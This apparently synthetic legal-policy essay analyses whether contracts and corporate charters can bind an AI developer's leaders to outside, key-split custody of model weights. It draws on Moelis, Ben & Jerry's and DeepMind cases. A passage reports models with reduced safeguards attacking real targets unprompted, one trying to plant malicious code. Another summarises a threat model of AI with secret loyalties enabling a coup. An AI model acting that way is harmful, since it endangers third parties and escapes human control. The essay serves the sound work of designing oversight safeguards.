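# Can the Law Stop an AI Company's Leaders from Undoing Outside Custody of Model Weights?

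## What weight custody is, and what leaders could do to it

A weight custody arrangement divides control over an advanced AI model between the company that built it and people outside the company, so that the company's leaders cannot use or move the model alone. It combines cryptography and secure hardware with legal measures, which may include contracts, corporate documents, trusts or regulation. The technical measures can stop an executive from opening a file, but they cannot stop a board from voting to end the arrangement. Anyone who wants custody to hold against the leadership (the executives and directors who run the company, together with founders who control its votes) therefore needs to know how courts would respond if the leadership tried to end it. In the United States, that is largely a question of Delaware law, because the leading American developers are organised there.

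As of December 2026, there is no public record of a frontier developer (one of the few companies building the most capable models) being legally bound to outside custody of its weights. The argument must therefore rely on related cases and a hypothetical one.

### Weights, keys and thresholds

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they make up most of an AI model. When Anthropic announced stronger protections for its models in May 2025, it said that someone who obtained the weights could use a model without the company's safeguards. Ordinary customers use such a model through a chat product or a programming interface, where the developer can refuse a request, log it or close the account. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without going through the developer. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines open-weight models as those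 whose weights the developer has put up for download, so that anyone can run, retrain or inspect them. A frontier model's weights fill several terabytes, so copying them takes time, but a copy works as well as the original.

Encryption at rest means storing that file in a scrambled form that only a key can undo. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted model format, assumes an adversary who has the entire file and can copy it and probe it with any available tool, but lacks the key. Recovering anything useful should be computationally infeasible for that adversary. *CryptoTensors* also assumes that the service storing the keys is trustworthy, and leaves protecting that service out of scope. But custody against a company's own leaders depends on that protection, because encryption that keeps out thieves doesn't stop a chief executive who can order the key released.

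The usual remedy is to split the key. A threshold scheme divides it into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them can rebuild the key but fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic construction in 1979. For a threshold of three, take the curve f(x) = s + ax + bx², where s is the key and a and b are random numbers, and give each holder one point on the curve. Any three holders can use their points to work out the curve, and therefore s. Two holders who pool their points learn nothing about s, because every possible value of s has a curve that passes through both points. Real systems use modular arithmetic, but the idea is the same. *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI systems through many independent parties, uses such a scheme to keep a colluding minority from getting the keys.

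### The running example

Suppose a Delaware company has encrypted the weights of its strongest model and split the key into five shares. Unlocking the weights takes three shares, and the company holds two. Three outside *custodians*, people or bodies its leaders don't control, hold one each.

Requiring three of five shares protects the weights less than it sounds, because the company already holds two and needs only one of the three custodians to agree. The custodians can block it only if all three refuse. If the company held one share, it would need two custodians, which is safer if one is corrupt or frightened but more awkward if one is ill or bankrupt. The company also takes a risk, since it could never open its own model again if all three custodians lost their shares. A sensible board will therefore ask for an emergency exit before it signs, but a less sensible board that wants to undo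 custody will try that exit first.

The example also assumes hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights. A model has to be decrypted to run, and an operator who can read the weights at that moment can keep them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank the field's needs. Hardware enclaves that protect weights during use ranked fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights ranked eighth, both as work still to do. A recent open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, does not fill this gap. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, it lets a developer restrict which software can use its weights on a customer's machines. It was designed to protect the developer from the customer, not to protect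 anyone from the developer. Its public demonstration also used synthetic evidence in place of real chips, as *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports.

Stray copies could also undermine custody, since the company trained the model and once had the weights in readable form. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining weights to a few physical locations, with security against insiders that another party can verify. In the running example, all of this works and the encrypted copy is the only one. This assumption makes custody more secure than it would probably be in practice, but it isolates the legal problem.

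### Who acts when "the company" promises

Power in a Delaware corporation is divided among directors, officers and stockholders. The board of directors manages the business or oversees those who do. It appoints the officers, who run the company from day to day, signing contracts and instructing engineers. Stockholders do not manage the company, but they elect the directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter, the founding document that ranks above the bylaws. Where founders hold shares with extra votes, they can elect the board that supervises them, and the three groups may consist of largely the same people.

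The custodians in the example have an agreement with the company. The company's officers decide whether it performs that agreement, and its board decides whether it sues, settles, waives a right or accepts an amendment. In practice, then, the leaders administer any promise the company makes to restrain them. If the chief executive persuades one custodian to hand over a share in breach of the agreement, the company has the most obvious claim against that custodian, but the chief executive has a large say in whether the company brings it.

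They could escape it in four ways.

Leaders could *end* the arrangement. The board could give notice under the contract, let the contract lapse at renewal, or repeal the internal rule that created the arrangement.

They could *replace* the custodians without changing the structure. In the example, appointing one friendly custodian is enough, and this need not look like an attack, because custodians retire and somebody has to choose their successors.

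Leaders could *ignore* the custody arrangement. An engineer might keep a decrypted copy after a maintenance session, or the company might never encrypt its next model, which could make the encrypted one obsolete within a year.

Leaders could also leave the custody agreement in place and *change the company* by merging it into another, selling the weights, or moving the researchers and chips to an affiliate that never signed the agreement. The agreement would then bind only a shell company.

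Termination, replacement and restructuring tend to leave notices, minutes and filings that an outsider can react to, while secretly copying the weights may leave no record. These acts also call for different drafting, because a clause that makes termination nearly impossible may not apply to a successor model.

### Valid, enforceable, in time

Discussions of legal restraints on AI companies often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a court would treat the restraint as binding, given that corporate law entrusts management to the board and limits how far a board can sign that power away. The second is whether anyone could enforce it. Somebody must have *standing*, the legal right to bring the claim, and the judge must be willing to order compliance instead of awarding money. The third is whether the order would come in time, because it helps only if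 it arrives before the leaders have done what it forbids.

Suppose the agreement forbids replacing a custodian without the consent of the other two. The chief executive replaces one anyway on a Friday, the new custodian hands over a share that evening, and by Saturday there is a readable copy of the weights. Even if the clause is valid and a court later holds the appointment void, the copy will still exist.

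Conversely, a clause of doubtful validity may work in practice for months because the custodians decline to use their key shares and the leaders have to go to court to make them. The main advantage of holding a key share is that the leaders have to sue, whereas someone holding only a promise would have to sue to enforce it. This also makes replacing the custodians more tempting for leaders who would rather not litigate.

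### Why anyone worries about the leaders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest argument for guarding against a developer's own executives. It argues that a small group, or one person, could use AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber offence to take over a state, even an established democracy. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of other people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work removes the need for their cooperation.

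Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of danger. Leaders could staff institutions with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. They could build *secret loyalties* into models, which one generation then passes to the next. And a few people could gain *exclusive access* to the strongest capabilities. Weight custody bears most directly on exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive might demand such access on grounds of security or productivity, then use millions of highly capable systems to plan political strategy or hack military equipment. Custody also has some bearing on secret loyalties, since tampering with a model requires access to its weights or to the process that produces them.

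It follows, for Davidson and colleagues, that the most significant security threat inside an AI project is its senior executives, who may hold or demand the permissions they need. Security measures must withstand even them. The proposals include:

- confining models without safeguards to interfaces that log their use, or requiring several people's permission to reach them;
- dividing development between teams, and having more than one person review the code;
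- recording a digital fingerprint of the weights after training and keeping it in several safe places, so that later tampering shows;
- strong independent boards, access for outside auditors, and contracts that let companies and governments veto particularly dangerous projects.

"Several people" can mean two employees who report to the same chief executive. The running example takes the demand for security against executives literally, so the additional people are ones the chief executive cannot dismiss, at least according to the documents.

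The authors concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but they still expect the safeguards to help. They suggest that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, so a safeguard that determined effort could remove may still prevent most attempts. This is a good argument for custody, because it doesn't require custody to be anywhere near unbreakable. The authors also contend that some safeguards are hard for one party to remove alone, such as government oversight and contract terms that the other party would have to agree to change. Whether that is true of weight custody is a legal question, and the answer depends heavily on who the other party is.

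The main doubt is how likely such a seizure of power is. Davidson and colleagues expressly make no claim about how many people would attempt one this way. Davidson granted in an interview with Filan, on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, that coups are very rare in robust democracies. But he argued that past usurpers needed other people's help. In Ghana, for example, a military government met such widespread discontent that it handed power back. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. This is a reason to distrust the historical rate, but it does not supply a new one, and a sceptic may fairly say that the probability remains unknown.

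The argument, made in April 2025, also depended on AI far more capable than any that then existed. AI has since closed some of that gap in cyber offence. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models had internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten of 122 runs they acted against real targets, and one tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Nobody ordered those attacks, and they fall far short of toppling a government, but they give some idea of the capabilities a person with the bare weights of such a model would have.

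Custody can be worth having even if the risk of a coup is not high. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible usurper begins by seeking much more moderate amounts of power. If so, the first real test of a custody arrangement is likely to be an ordinary disagreement, such as one over custodians delaying a launch, and the judge will see it as a commercial dispute.

### What developers do in 2026

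Most of the public evidence on internal access comes from one company. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve any request for access. That rule is a threshold scheme in which employees hold every share. The controls are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as insiders who have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. As worded, that definition includes a chief executive who can request access.

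The exclusion was narrower until May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document setting out its safety commitments. Before then, the exclusion expressly covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can make such changes because the policy is its own, and it issued eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. An April 2026 revision allowed the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of its risk reports, but gave the Trust no power over keys. According to the security blogger's commentary, sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August, and Anthropic's position was that no frontier developer could yet defend against them.

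Less is public about other developers' controls. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) models a generic frontier company with much the same controls, and the fullest list it found was again Anthropic's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found that each developer's policy includes a commitment to secure the weights of more dangerous models against theft. But theft is the wrong category here, because a chief executive who opens the company's own model on the company's authority has not obviously stolen anything.

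The industry's most prominent joint pledge also did not bring in outside custodians. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment built on internal controls and independent audits. Duball described the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Görgen (2026) objected in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. The audits go to each company's own board, where the chief executive usually has a seat.

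## Contracts with outside custodians

The company in the running example could bind itself most directly by signing a contract with the three custodians. Companies often accept contractual restrictions, as when a borrower promises its bank not to take on more debt or a franchise owner promises not to change the recipe. Such a contract needs no new law and usually no stockholder vote. But the parties to a contract can usually agree to end it, and a Delaware board may lack the power to give up some decisions by contract.

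### The custody agreement, clause by clause

If the custodians are a university, a trust company and an audit firm, the company could sign one agreement with all of them or a separate agreement with each. Separate agreements are easier to negotiate but much weaker, because the company needs only one custodian's key share. If the university's contract is only with the company, the two can cancel it whenever they like, and the university can then hand over its share without breaking a promise to anyone. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, stated the general rule in 1919: "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." A clause forbidding cancellation doesn't help, because the same two parties can cancel that clause too.

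If the company, a university, a trust company and an audit firm all sign a single agreement, each custodian makes its promises to the other custodians as well as to the company. If the university hands over its share, the trust company and the audit firm can sue. No two signatories can release each other without the others' consent. This requirement adds little protection if the others would never refuse, and an audit firm that earns a tenth of its income from the company may consent to nearly anything.

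The custodians' duties are fairly easy to write. Each custodian must keep its share in secure hardware, show it to nobody and use it only for purposes on an agreed list. The company's duties are harder to write. It must encrypt the weights, keep no other readable copy and let an outsider check that it has done both, and it must repeat this for each new model. The contract should therefore cover every model above some level of capability or training cost, and someone other than the company should decide when a model has reached that level.

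If the contract runs for two years, leaders who dislike custody can wait for it to expire. If it has no stated term, an American court may well let either side end it on reasonable notice. A long fixed term, such as ten years, avoids both outcomes, but it also makes the contract look more like a permanent change to how the company is governed, which causes legal problems in Delaware.

Commercial contracts often let a customer terminate for convenience, which means without giving a reason. A custody agreement cannot allow this. It still has to allow termination for cause, because a custodian may become careless, corrupt or insolvent, but leaders can allege a cause at any time. The safer rule is that the custodian keeps its share until an arbitrator has decided the matter. If the arbitrator upholds the termination, the share goes to a successor custodian. Drafters can easily forget to require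 this transfer to a successor, because a standard services contract obliges the supplier to return the customer's property when the work ends. In the running example, that clause would give the company its third share.

The contract should also keep the company from filling vacancies. The remaining custodians, or an independent body such as an arbitration institution, could choose a successor from candidates who meet criteria set in the contract. Those criteria need protection too, because anyone who can rewrite them can disqualify a sitting custodian without formally removing them.

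Amending the contract raises a similar problem. If all three custodians must agree to every change, a single custodian who falls ill can block an urgent repair to the cryptography. If a majority can approve any change, the company's leaders need the support of only two custodians to undo the arrangement. One compromise is to require unanimity for changes that make the weights easier to access and a majority for all others.

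The company will probably pay for all this, and it can stop paying. Under ordinary contract law, a supplier may stop working if its customer seriously defaults, so leaders who want the custodians gone could benefit from not paying them. The company should therefore put the fees for the whole term into a separate account at signing, and the custodians should have a duty to guard the shares whether or not anyone pays them. The account should also cover legal costs, because a frontier developer can outspend a university for years and a custodian that cannot afford lawyers is unlikely to resist for long.

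### What software escrow offers as a model

Businesses have long used a three-party agreement much like this one. A bank that depends on licensed software usually receives only the finished program, and worries that the developer will go bankrupt or stop fixing faults. So the bank, the developer and a specialist agent sign a software escrow agreement, and the developer gives the agent the source code, the human-readable version that programmers need for repairs. If the developer fails in one of the ways the agreement lists, the bank asks the agent for the code. The agent tells the developer, who typically has a couple of weeks to object. If the developer objects, the agent keeps the code until the parties settle or an arbitrator or court decides.

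Custodians could adopt several of these practices. During a dispute, an escrow agent's duty is to keep the deposit, so it doesn't have to decide who is right. If the developer stops paying, the agent commonly has to warn the customer, who can pay the bill instead. Agents also sell verification, testing whether the deposit is complete and builds the program. A custody agreement needs a similar test to confirm that the encrypted file contains the real model.

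Escrow, however, is meant to get code to a customer if the developer fails, and the developer keeps its own working copy throughout. The agent never has to keep the developer away from its own property, so we can learn little from escrow's long commercial record about whether an agent could withstand a determined developer. An escrow customer also has money at stake and will pay lawyers to enforce the agreement, whereas weight custody protects the public, who are not parties to the contract.

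A commercial party with something to lose could fill part of that gap. A lender might require outside custody as a condition of a loan, or a cloud provider might require it as a condition of supplying chips. To end custody, the company would then also have to persuade the lender or repay the loan. A company with plenty of cash may be willing to repay.

### What a Delaware board can promise

All of this assumes that the board has the power to sign. Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation statute puts a corporation's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Every contract limits what a board can do later, and an ordinary one, such as a ten-year lease, is still valid. But since *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), Delaware courts have refused to enforce agreements that take away too much of the directors' duty to use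 their own judgment.

The leading modern dispute concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank. When Ken Moelis took it public in 2014, he held 96.8 percent of the votes, and a separate agreement required the board to get his approval for most major steps, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). The agreement listed 18 categories of decision. The West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund bought stock in November 2014 and sued in March 2023.

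In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, of Delaware's Court of Chancery, struck down the approval rights and several other terms. Laster distinguished commercial contracts, which section 141(a) largely leaves alone, from internal governance arrangements, which it limits. Several features pointed towards governance:

- the counterparty was an insider, such as a stockholder;
- the terms dictated how the board could use its powers;
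- the restriction protected no underlying exchange of goods, services or credit;
- the natural remedy for a breach was a court order and not money;
- the company had no practical way out.

Laster also observed that Moelis could have obtained much the same control lawfully through the charter.

Many companies had similar agreements with founders or investors, and the legislature acted within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a corporation make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). The corporation may promise not to take specified actions, or to take them only if specified "persons or bodies" consent. The board sets the minimum consideration for the promise. The promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter, or if Delaware law would forbid it even in a charter.

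On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The result depended on whether the terms were void or voidable. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain that a void act can be challenged at any time, whereas a company can ratify a voidable one, and a challenger who waits too long can lose the right to attack it. The court found the terms at most voidable because the company could have achieved the same result by some lawful means. The fund's claim had arisen in 2014, and HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the court measured the delay against a three-year limit. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) says the Supreme Court left open whether the approval rights were valid and avoided the substance of the new section 122(18).

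A statute therefore authorizes contracts with stockholders, but a contract with anyone else must still satisfy section 141(a). The fullest explanation of that requirement is in an opinion that the Supreme Court reversed without deciding whether its reasoning was right.

### Is a custody agreement commercial or governance?

In the example, the university, the trust company and the audit firm own no stock and hold no office in the company, which favours treating their agreement as commercial. The company pays them for safekeeping, a service that banks and escrow agents routinely sell. The agreement concerns one asset, and the board can still hire, borrow, set prices and start new research without asking anyone.

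A stockholder challenging the agreement would argue that this description is much too favorable. The company could rent a vault without giving the vault's owner a veto. The custodians' purpose is to stop the directors from doing things they would otherwise have the power to do, and the agreement's opening paragraph probably says so. The weights may also be worth more than everything else the company owns. Money would not repair a breach, and the company cannot end the agreement at will. On Laster's reasoning, these facts suggest that the agreement is a governance arrangement.

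The result probably depends on which actions need the custodians' consent. Suppose approved hardware can run the model for ordinary customers without anyone's approval, and the custodians vote only when someone wants to make a readable copy of the weights or move them elsewhere. That is close to a borrower's promise not to sell the factory that secures its loan, and a court would probably accept it. If the custodians also had to approve each product launch and each large customer, the agreement would resemble the one Moelis had. The answer is uncertain for agreements between these two versions, and no Delaware court appears to have ruled on anything like a weight custody agreement.

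Tying custody to a loan or a supply of chips would help, because the restriction would then protect a genuine exchange. The company could also try to rely on section 122(18) by selling each custodian some stock. The section sets no minimum holding, so a single share might be enough. However, it covers contracts with stockholders "in their capacity as such", and a judge might doubt that a university that bought one share to guard a key was acting as a stockholder. An investor could instead sign the contract, which would name the custodians as the bodies whose consent the company needs. That agreement would be legally stronger, but the investor and the company might be able to end it between them, which is the weakness the four-party contract was meant to fix. The statute also does not excuse directors from their fiduciary duties, so a stockholder could still argue that they breached those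 duties by signing.

The *Moelis* ruling makes custody contracts somewhat safer from legal challenge as time passes. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026) expects the ruling to make it harder in practice for stockholders to challenge such agreements. Because a company could put custody terms in its charter, the court's reasoning implies that a custody contract should also be voidable at worst, and a stockholder who waited more than three years to challenge it would probably lose. The risk is greatest in the first three years, especially if a friendly stockholder sues and the leaders defend the contract weakly. The custodians should have a contractual right to defend it themselves.

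The outcome is less clear if the custodians sued and the company argued in its defence that its own contract was invalid. The Supreme Court dealt with a plaintiff who had waited too long, and a company raising a defence is in a different position. The custodians would argue that the company had ratified the agreement by performing it for years. That is a respectable argument, but a board that only wanted delay could contest it for a long time.

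### What Unilever promised Ben & Jerry's

The best real test of an arrangement like this is the Ben & Jerry's case. Section 141(a) played no part because Ben & Jerry's is a Vermont company and New York law governs its main contract. The case shows what an owner can do to an independent body even when nobody disputes that the owner had the power to make its promises.

Unilever, the consumer goods group, agreed in April 2000 to buy Ben & Jerry's for $43.60 a share, or $326 million (Unilever, 2000). It persuaded the company, which had a long record of political activism, by promising an independent board that would outlast the sale. Unilever's lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, later said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The remark appears in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the charitable foundation filed jointly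 with the independent directors.

Ben Cohen, one of the two founders, later made the merger agreement public as an exhibit to a court statement, *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022). Under the agreement, the board had 11 seats. Seven belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors, and Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, filled one. Conopco promised to elect the independent directors' candidates, and to remove an independent director only when a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. The agreement made the board "custodians" of the brand's image and gave it primary responsibility for the social mission. The board could also veto new products, marketing and licences that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Conopco kept control of the finances and operations, and had final authority over the annual business plan. It also chose the chief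 executive, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith.

These powers were strong on paper, but they were weakened by section 9.07 of the agreement, which set out who could enforce which promise.

| Promise in the merger agreement | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Social mission, brand veto, consultation over the chief executive, yearly charitable giving | Only the parties, meaning Conopco and Ben & Jerry's itself |
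| Appointment and removal of directors | Individual directors, and nominees whom the company failed to appoint |
| Jobs, wages, a base in Vermont, a social venture fund | Two named people acting jointly, with Unilever's subsidiary paying their legal fees |
| A one-time gift of at least $5 million to the foundation | The foundation |

After the sale Conopco owned Ben & Jerry's, so only a subsidiary could enforce the central promises, and only against its own parent. The public may well have thought otherwise, because Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The merger agreement does contain such a power, but it covers wages, jobs and the venture fund, not the mission or the veto.

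### The licence and the injunction

This hardly mattered for about twenty years. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, which meant ending its arrangement with its Israeli licensee. According to the directors' January 2025 filing in *Ben & Jerry's Homemade Inc v. Unilever PLC et al* (2025), Unilever said at the time that it had "always recognised" the board's right to make decisions about its social mission.

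The decision led seven American states to sell pension holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion, and the company's market value fell by $20 billion or more over the following months, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Investors had other complaints about Unilever at the time, including a failed bid for GSK's consumer health business, so the boycott can't account for the whole fall. But the boycott still made the independent board a problem for Unilever's shareholders.

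In late June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to the licensee, Avi Zinger, with permanent rights to the brand in Israel and the territories. Ben & Jerry's board had not consented. Ben & Jerry's sued on 5 July, after the sale had closed, and asked for an injunction. Judge Andrew Carter refused it on 22 August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown irreparable harm or confusion among customers (DiNapoli and Stempel, 2022, *Ben & Jerry's loses bid to halt sales in West Bank*). He called the harm "too speculative", even though the parties had agreed in the contract that any breach would cause irreparable damage.

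The board had a veto but held nothing Unilever needed to complete the sale. Custodians with key shares would be in a stronger position, because anyone who bought the weights over their objection would receive an encrypted file and still need a third share to open it.

The parties settled in December 2022. According to the directors, Unilever again promised to respect the board's primary responsibility for the mission and to get the board's approval for decisions affecting it. Unilever also agreed to charitable payments, including $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which buys from Palestinian farmers. The sale stood, leaving in place a permanent licence of the kind the arrangement was meant to prevent.

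### Removing the chief executive and the board

The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza, and later added a claim that it had barred a post criticising Donald Trump in January 2025. Unilever denied censoring the company.

The dispute also reached the chief executive, Dave Stever. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief quotes a Unilever executive as telling Stever in 2024, "You need to fix your board", and threatening dismissal if the directors did not change. In March 2025 Unilever told the board it meant to replace Stever and gave it four days to respond. The directors say this made the promised consultation a sham. Unilever maintains that Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Stempel (2026), in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. No court has decided which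 account is right, but the owner's power over the chief executive matters to custodians in either case. Someone inside an AI company has to run the encryption, admit the inspectors and report new models. If the leaders can replace that person with someone more compliant, the custodians may be left with valid key shares to a model the company no longer uses.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as Magnum and kept just under 20 percent of the new company. Magnum had told investors that the special governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change. The directors' brief gives the following sequence. The spin-off took effect on 6 December. Between 12 and 15 December Magnum adopted new governance documents for Ben & Jerry's, including a nine-year limit on directors' service, which counted years already served, and a code of conduct that directors had to sign. It used the new rules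 to remove the chair, Anuradha Mittal, at once and told two other directors, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, that they could serve only until the end of the year. It refused to seat a new director whom the independent directors had chosen and whom its own chief executive had welcomed days earlier. It changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet without any independent director present.

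The 2000 agreement allowed a director to be removed only if an independent director asked for it in writing, and none had. Magnum answered that it had removed nobody, but had lawfully amended the bylaws so that the directors no longer qualified. It also argued that they had given up any objection by accepting earlier bylaw changes in 2022. The directors replied that disqualifying someone breaks the same promise if it has the effect of removing them, and that most of the directors Magnum disqualified had served for less than nine years.

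Magnum has also called Mittal "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. A custody agreement should leave accusations of misconduct like Magnum's to an arbitrator.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. The directors had pointed out that they were not parties to the merger agreement, so if they could not sue in the company's name, the promises about the mission could be enforced only if Unilever, or a chief executive it had appointed, decided to sue Unilever. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the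 limits on its power to sue, as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). But he held that the agreement listed all of the board's powers and that suing for the company was not among them.

The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, because section 9.07 gave them rights of their own, though only on appointment and removal. That difference in drafting decided much of the case. Claims over missed payments under the 2022 settlement also survived. But Mittal had ceased to be chair eight months before the ruling. A week after it, Cohen said the fight was about whether the company would "continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with", as Wells-Spackman (2026) reported in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*.

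As a simple first repair to a custody agreement, the custodians should sign in their own names and have their own right to enforce every clause, with the company funding their lawyers in advance. The agreement should also treat any new qualification, age limit or code of conduct that would unseat a sitting custodian as a removal. And it should bind whoever ends up controlling the weights, since Castel let Magnum replace Unilever as the main defendant even though Magnum did not exist as a separate company when Unilever made the promises.

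A harder problem is that the veto held by Ben & Jerry's independent directors hurt the owner so much that it had good reason to spend years getting rid of them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses the case to argue for guardians whom investors can remove. Custodians who blocked the release of a valuable model would face a richer and more impatient opponent than those directors did.

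### DeepMind's agreement with Google

DeepMind may once have obtained something closer to weight custody. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* that DeepMind's founders had secured an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" when Google bought the company in 2014. By that account, an ethics board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. The companies have not published the agreement or named the board's members, although a source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it.

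Nobody is known to have invoked it. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure. DeepMind's founders probably did not think the 2014 agreement was enough, since the company spent years asking for such a structure.

The reported terms leave Google two ways to avoid the agreement. It takes effect only when DeepMind has built artificial general intelligence, and people in the field still disagree about what would count. Unless the agreement names someone independent to decide, Google could deny for years that DeepMind had built it. Google also merged DeepMind in 2023 with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and the combined unit now builds the Gemini models. Anyone trying to enforce the agreement today would first have to show which of Google's weights it covers.

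## Charter provisions and the votes that can remove them

DeepMind's agreement with Google was a private contract, and outsiders still can't read it. A company that wanted its promise of outside custody to be public and harder to undo could put that promise in its charter. Anyone can get a copy of a charter from the state, and the directors can't change it on their own.

### What a charter adds to a contract

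Directors need a stockholder vote to change a charter clause, and until they get one they have no authority to act against it. By contrast, they can break a contract and offer to pay damages, and they can often repeal a bylaw themselves, because most Delaware charters let directors amend the bylaws. A charter clause also avoids most of the doubt over section 141(a), which makes an exception for charters.

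Rules that require more than a majority vote are also safer in the charter than in the bylaws. In *Frechter v. Zier*, the Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that required a two-thirds vote to remove a director, because Delaware's statute lets a simple majority remove directors and a bylaw can't override the statute (Zeberkiewicz and Norman, 2017).

A first attempt at a custody clause might read:

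> The company shall not make a readable copy of a covered model's weights, or move those weights out of approved hardware, unless two of the three custodians consent in writing. Amending or repealing this article requires the votes of 85 percent of the outstanding voting power.

This is stricter than the cryptography in the running example, where the company needs only one custodian's key share. If one custodian gives in, the company can open the file, but doing so violates its charter. The charter also has to define "covered model" and "approved hardware", since a board that could redefine them could make the clause ineffective without amending it. Technical details that change every year, such as the type of chip, fit better in a separate agreement that the board and the custodians can update together. Otherwise the company would need a stockholder vote to replace a faulty component.

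### Counting the votes

Section 242 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets out how a corporation amends its charter. The board first passes a resolution that contains the amendment and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote, and the amendment normally passes if holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock support it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Stockholders can't start the process, so a board that favours custody can decline to propose its repeal, at least until the founders elect a different board.

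Founders who hold 50.1 percent of the votes can remove a charter provision on their own if removal takes a simple majority. If it takes a larger fraction *t*, founders with a fraction *f* of the votes also need (*t* − *f*) / (1 − *f*) of everyone else's votes. At a two-thirds threshold, founders with 50.1 percent need another 16.6 percentage points, which is about 33 percent of the votes they don't hold.

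| Threshold | Points the founders still need | Share of the other votes needed | Share needed if a fifth of the other votes go uncast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 16.6 | 33% | 42% |
| 75 percent | 24.9 | 50% | 62% |
| 85 percent | 34.9 | 70% | 87% |

Employees with shares and a few friendly early investors could probably supply a third of the other votes, but 70 percent would be much harder. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, one way to change the Long-Term Benefit Trust provisions in an earlier version of Anthropic's charter required meeting a threshold of 75 percent, later 85 percent, along with approval from 75 percent of the directors.

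A supermajority requirement only protects custody from the founders if other investors disagree with them. Investors who would fight the founders over pay might help them end a restraint that delays products. A high threshold also makes custody hard to improve, because at 85 percent, anyone with slightly more than 15 percent of the votes can block an amendment that would fix a flaw.

Under Section 242, if a charter requires a supermajority for some action, only the same supermajority can change that requirement. A custody threshold that investors accept when they buy their shares should also be much safer than one a board adopts during a fight for control. FindLaw's *Del. Ch. Strikes Down Defensive Supermajority Bylaw As Disproportionate to Threat* describes how the packaging company Shorewood resisted a takeover with a bylaw that demanded a two-thirds vote. Management held 24 percent of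 the shares, so at 90 percent turnout its opponents could reach only 66 percent. The board cut the requirement to 60 percent just before trial, but the court still struck it down.

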